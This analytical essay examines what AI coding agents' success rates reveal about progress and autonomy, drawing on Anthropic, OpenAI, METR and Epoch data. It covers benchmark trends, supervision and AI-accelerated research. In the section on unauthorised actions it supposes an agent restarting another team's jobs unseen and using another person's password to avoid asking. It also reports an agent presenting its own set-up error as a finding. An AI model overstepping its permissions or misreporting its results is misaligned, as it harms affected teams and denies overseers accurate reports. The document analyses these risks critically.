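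If a larger developer made a similar change, its models could suddenly start improving faster on open-ended work than on bounded work. This is only a possibility, since Anthropic's report doesn't describe how it trained the models in its chart. FrontierSmith's problems are also very different from an engineer's vague request. Each has a precise objective and a single program as its answer, and the training involved no long sessions with tools. When He and colleagues gave the synthetic problems to existing agents, the runs were long, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took around 113 turns. They propose training on such runs next.

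Another way to train a model on vague tasks is to reward it according to a judge's verdicts. The agent may get better at the work, and it may also learn what satisfies that kind of judge. If a similar judge then measures the success rate, both effects could raise it.

### OpenAI's gains by length of task

OpenAI's figures don't clearly show larger gains on harder tasks. EconoTimes reports the unaided success rates for March and October 2026, which are enough to calculate the same measures as for Anthropic.

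| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Fall in failures | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 30% | 2.9 times |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 25% | 3.6 times |

Whether agents improved more on short or long tasks depends on the measure. They improved more on the shorter tasks if one counts failures, but more on the longer ones if one uses odds.

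The step model fits these rates with a single increase in the success rate per step. If the shorter tasks have 10 steps, success at each step rose from about 86.3% to 92.5%. If the longer tasks have 14 steps, the same increase raises their overall success rate from 13% to 34%, one point below OpenAI's figure. This is again a weak test because there are only two groups, but there is no reason in these data to think that agents made special progress on the longer tasks.

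OpenAI sorts tasks by time and Anthropic sorts them by openness, so the two patterns needn't agree. The difference in the size of the gains is harder to explain. Anthropic's open-ended tier and OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks started at similar success rates, but Anthropic's tier gained more than twice as many points in less time. A ceiling can't explain this, because both groups had plenty of room to improve. Claude may have improved more than OpenAI's models did, or improved earlier. OpenAI's method, which in September relied on confirmable outcomes, may also have been less likely to count unclear successes.

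OpenAI's time estimates are also uncertain. In a study of code changes, Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each change would take a person. The models closely agreed on how to rank the changes by length, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. At the October rates, if the tasks in OpenAI's longer group were 2.5 times shorter, the group's success rate would be about 50% instead of 35%. Such errors would affect the comparison between March and October only if the estimates changed between those months. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison, and if it applied that method to both months, the error should largely cancel.

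### Gains on identical tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested old and new models on the same tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon. The trend they found therefore can't come from a change in the mix of tasks. Lenient judges have little influence on it either, because programs score most of METR's tasks.

The gain in Anthropic's open-ended tier was larger than METR's trend implies. Anthropic puts the trend's doubling time at roughly four months, or two doublings between September and May. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling adds about 0.41 to the log-odds of success at any given task length, so two doublings would multiply the odds by about 2.3. That matches the rise in Anthropic's trivial tier, but the odds in the open-ended tier rose by a factor of 12.7, which would take about six doublings.

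The comparison is rough, because the slope comes from one model and METR's tasks are tidier than an engineer's daily work. In METR's early results, agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. This doesn't support the possibility that agents improved at exactly the things tidy tasks leave out, such as working out what the user wants. However, even the messier tasks were only mildly messy, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

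In one of its own two tests on fixed material, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are strong evidence of real improvement, but the task has a fixed goal and instant feedback.

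The other test is closer to open-ended work. Anthropic took 129 moments from real investigations in which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%. With 129 cases, that 13-point gain has a margin of error of up to 12 points. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring Claude.

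The 13-point gain is much smaller than the 50-point rise in the session success rate over almost the same months. Both can be true because a session involves many decisions, and a small improvement in each can add up to a large improvement in the success rate of whole sessions.

Outside evidence also comes mainly from well-defined work. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI also notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less defined goals.

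These results make real improvement the most likely main cause of the rise on open-ended tasks, but they don't establish that it accounts for all 50 points. METR's trend and Anthropic's tier differ enough that easier tasks and lenient verdicts could explain a good deal of the rise.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could settle much of this by running old and new models on the same open-ended tasks, some from November 2025 and some from May 2026. Each task would include the engineer's opening request and a copy of the files as they were at the time.

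| Invented success rates | November's tasks | May's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November's model | 26% | 45% |
| May's model | 60% | 76% |

With these results, the better model would account for 34 points of the rise measured on November's tasks, or 31 points measured on May's. The easier tasks would account for the remaining 16 to 19 points. If only the mix of tasks had changed, as in the example of easy and hard tasks, the two rows would be identical.

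Engineers who don't know which model did the work should also grade the attempts. If the Claude judge rates May's model far higher on identical tasks but the engineers see little difference, the judge has become more lenient. If the engineers also rate it far higher, the improvement is real. The sorter should be given only the opening request, so that what happens later in the session can't influence the tier. Idea divergence could provide a further check on the sorting, because it measures how many different approaches a problem allows, however the request is worded.

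Rerunning old tasks with a newer model has practical problems. The newer model may have seen the solution to a task during training. The software around the model has also changed, so both models should use the same version of Claude Code. Real sessions include the engineer's later replies, which a simulated user only approximates. Some incidents, such as tens of thousands of crashing training jobs, are too large to recreate.

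For new work, Anthropic could instead assign each open-ended session at random to the current model or an older one, so that both models get about the same mix of tasks and users. With 100 sessions each, the margin of error would be about 14 points, which is small enough to test a claimed gain of 50 points. Engineers would lose some time when they were assigned the weaker model.

An easier check uses only the existing records. While engineers keep using one version of the model, its ability stays the same, so a steady rise in its success rate would have to come from the tasks, the users or updates to the surrounding software. A jump in the week a new model arrives would suggest that the model caused the improvement. Anthropic's chart covers six stages of model release between September and May, so the company could make this comparison several times.

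The company could also publish the success rate for each kind of work within a tier, along with each kind's share of sessions. Readers could then recalculate May's rate using November's shares. This wouldn't catch changes within a category, such as engineers choosing easier crashes to investigate. Even a frozen set of tasks would need this breakdown, since METR (2026) found its own trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". A set made up mostly of crashes would show how fast agents are improving at investigating crashes, but might show almost nothing about their progress at planning the next quarter.

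## What success rates show about autonomy

If most of the rise on open-ended tasks is real, agents now finish many vague jobs that used to require corrections from engineers. This is direct evidence that agents have one kind of autonomy, the ability to finish without help, though only on tasks that people chose to delegate. It is weaker evidence that an agent can choose a good method, and very little evidence that it can choose a worthwhile goal. Researchers have tested those abilities separately.

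### How long agents run

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, was nearly five hours, but it measures how long tasks take a person, so it can't be compared directly with the length of Claude's turns. In the case of the crashing training jobs, Claude did two to three days of human work in about two hours, or 8 to 12 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a 42-minute turn would cover roughly six to eight hours of human work, so the longest turns may already have matched the horizon. A median turn would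 cover six to nine minutes.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so existing models could probably already have run for longer. That inference is reasonable, but the comparison with METR's horizon adds little support. The horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and an engineer has good reason to check on tasks that long.

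### Supervision behind a successful session

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in over 40%. Even these experienced users approved at least some actions in more than half of their sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. An interruption doesn't always mean that the agent has made a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

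On complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Approving an action or answering a question isn't a correction, so a session in which an engineer approved forty actions and chose between two designs can still count as a success under Anthropic's rule. We can't tell from the session what the agent would have done alone. Suppose 76 of 100 sessions succeed without corrections, and in 30 of those the agent asked a question first. If it would have guessed wrong in a third of those 30, only 66 of the 100 sessions would have succeeded with nobody there to answer.

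Anthropic's data on its own staff show that the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If interventions were spread randomly across sessions, an average of 3.3 would leave only about 4% of sessions without any. Far more sessions than that were succeeding without corrections by then, so either the interventions were concentrated in a minority of sessions, or the judge would not have counted many of them as corrections. More directly, OpenAI found that over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so success on a task does not show that the agent worked independently.

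Human supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. Among actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. People may therefore be supervising agents least closely on the tasks where agents are most likely to make mistakes.

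### Actions that nobody authorised

The 76% success rate is based on the result and the corrections, not on whether the engineer had authorised what the agent did along the way.

In a different version of the debugging session, Claude could restart another team's jobs to test a theory about the crash, then find the faulty flag and confirm the fix. The engineer would be pleased and never learn about the restarts, and the other team would assume the cluster was unstable. The judge would pass the session because it shows a working fix and no complaint. Even if the restarts were in the record, the judge might miss them, since the best judge in AgentHorizon correctly identified only 24% of unwanted side effects.

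Open-ended requests make such cases more likely because they rarely list what the agent may use or change. The engineer in the real session gave Claude access to the cluster, which made many actions possible, but presumably didn't intend to permit all of them.

A rule that counts interventions can even favour an agent that oversteps its authority. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 12% of the time to request missing credentials or access and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. An agent that uses somebody else's password from a configuration file, instead of stopping to ask for one, finishes without help and may have a higher success rate as a result.

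Most unauthorised actions are probably harmless, and people can undo many of the others. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including an irreversible one if such actions were spread evenly across runs. They are probably concentrated in agents whose job is to send things.

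A company could deal with this by marking any session in which the agent exceeded its permissions as a failure, whatever the result, as METR does with cheating. It would need to check logs of the agent's actions against a record of what the agent was allowed to do, and many vague requests don't provide one.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

When an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow network or a crashing job, the agent has to keep deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this ability at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

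The November model's score of 51% means that it did better than the researcher about half the time, at moments Anthropic had deliberately chosen because the researcher went wrong. This suggests that the model was below parity with researchers. In the control, which used 127 strong moves by researchers, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

An agent working alone would face both kinds of decision without knowing which was which. If researchers took a detour at one decision in ten, and the judge preferred the model's choice at 64% of detours and 20% of other decisions, it would prefer the model's choice about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). At those rates, researchers would have to take a detour at about two thirds of their decisions before the model's choices were preferred half the time. The real figure is uncertain because Anthropic tested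 only clear detours and especially strong moves, and most decisions are neither. Still, the test supports using Claude as a second opinion much more than letting it run the investigation.

The judge also knew that the researcher's detour had failed, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have failed too. Anthropic accepts that the test doesn't compare models with people on equal terms, and uses it mainly to compare models with one another. For that purpose, the 13-point improvement matters more than either score.

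### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided the problem of untried suggestions by running every experiment that a model proposed. Their benchmark has eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Because the same agent writes the code for every model, differences in the results come mainly from which experiments the models choose and what they conclude from them.

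Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming agent and the same budget. They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline and compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

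Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best expert on each task, which is a harder comparison than the typical expert. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On tasks like these, a current agent can choose a better method than most specialists would.

The pace of improvement depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two rates can differ because progress within an attempt tends to slow down. If the expert needs the last 20 hours to make a small improvement, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's score in half the time.

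Another result limits how much autonomy the multiplier implies. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the model had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, and by a similar proportion for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted these versions of the tasks, so they might have struggled too. If Opus 5.5 lost the same share, its advantage over the experts would almost disappear.

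The models were also worse than experts at telling real improvements from chance. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An agent that mistakes chance for progress can still score well when someone else has supplied a reliable measure, but doing so is risky in an investigation without one.

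Neither the 540 model submissions that the researchers examined nor the experts' submissions contained an invented component, meaning one absent from the published literature. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were less original than the experts. The tasks evidently reward good choices among known methods, which is also much of what engineers want from an agent diagnosing a fault.

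### Choosing goals

TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer, by testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Their choices on 92 pairs were compared with those of experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before settling on a preference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

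Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error around 60% is about 10 points, so the model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers had kept only judgements they felt strongly about, which should have made the pairs easier than most real choices between projects. However, nobody carried out the proposals, so the score measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Fable 5 has also had several successors, which may do better.

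The ability to choose goals is hard to train and to test. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. Consistent with this, when Kinniment and colleagues at METR gave models a task on designing new evaluations, staff found none of the designs useful.

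### Judging finished work

Epoch AI tests whether models can do its employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which used tasks that staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. The round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the work against a rubric reflecting what it expects from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

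The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In the November round, Hong tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard.

The 65% is a share of rubric items, not a success rate. If success requires meeting the standard in full, every model's success rate was zero. Hong and colleagues stress that they would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. But the success rate also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task that agents master, its success rate can stay near zero while agents take over more of the job.

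In some of the failures, the agent misjudged its own results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused the problem.

That preference matters for autonomy because an agent working alone has to decide when its work is good enough to hand over. If it prefers its own weak draft to a better human version, extra time for revision may not help, and someone else has to check the work.

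### From finished tasks to faster progress

Companies care about success rates largely because they expect agents to speed up their work as a whole. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

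Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's main estimate from it is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

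Agents may not have caused the whole increase. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the increase, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at twice its earlier pace with AI and 1.2 times its earlier pace without it, so AI makes its progress about two thirds faster.

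Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Full access might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own statements were also so cautious that they were slightly misleading. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

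The estimated doubling of pace is much smaller than the increase in the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap outside Anthropic, where AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

| What increased | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Output of Anthropic's research staff by their own estimate, March 2026 | Working without AI | 4 times (median) |
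| Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-specified tasks, late 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |
| Coding activity of developers on GitHub | Working without AI tools | up to 2.8 times |
| Software releases by those developers | Working without AI tools | 1.3 times |

These rows cover different people and periods, so the exact ratios between them mean little, apart from the last two. In those, each release had up to about twice as much coding activity behind it as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into better or larger releases, and agents may save their work in smaller pieces. But a release also requires somebody to decide that the software is ready and worth publishing, and a coding agent's success rate doesn't measure how quickly people make that decision.

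### The case that automated execution compounds

Anthropic argues that its research would keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. In its account, major new ideas are years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are now good at that kind of work. If people spend their time setting the direction, which is a small part of the work, each person can steer far more research than before. The faster research then produces better agents, which speed up the next round.

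Anthropic also thinks that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. TasteVal supports this for the choice of experiments. Computing time is scarce in AI research, so halving the computing hours a model needs to reach the same result is worth as much as doubling the speed of the hardware. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because their tasks use a single chip and have quick, reliable scoring.

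METR's findings fit this case too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The result also exceeded the predictions of some informed observers, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

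Controlled experiments may have understated the benefits of recent agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its trials randomly assign developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without AI. The trials therefore missed some of the work that AI helps with most.

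The acceleration led METR to question Anthropic's safety assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The case that judgement and review remain the limit

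Critics doubt that much higher reported output means research as a whole is moving that much faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines fourfold productivity strictly, as AI being as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers this very unlikely. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat below the fourfold estimate in its March survey.

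The disagreement is largely about how much of the work agents can speed up. Suppose they make a share p of the original work s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. The overall speedup is then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers and which Anthropic applies to organisations. If agents do 57% of the work eight times as fast, the work as a whole gets done twice as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could make it only 2.3 times as fast. If agents speed up 95% of the work by the same factor, the whole gets done about six times as fast, with a limit of 20 times. Anthropic's argument requires something like the second situation, where setting direction is only a few per cent of the work.

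But the human share of the work can grow. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to read, and that its staff have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. A person also has to supply requirements the agent didn't know to ask for, and agents in SWE-CoWork lost track of many requirements of this kind.

The need for review limits the value of a higher success rate. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes reviewing each attempt by an agent and another 50 minutes repairing each failed one. At a success rate of 26%, a finished task takes an average of 47 minutes of the engineer's time. At 76% it takes 22 minutes, so nearly tripling the success rate roughly doubles the number of tasks the engineer can get through. Even at 100%, each task would take 10 minutes to review.

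Beyond that point, the engineer can go faster only by reviewing less. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change before it merges, and a reliable automatic reviewer could save most of those 10 minutes. Automatic reviewers are not yet that reliable on difficult cases. The wrong patches in the Django study had all passed a set of tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort still accepted 45% of them.
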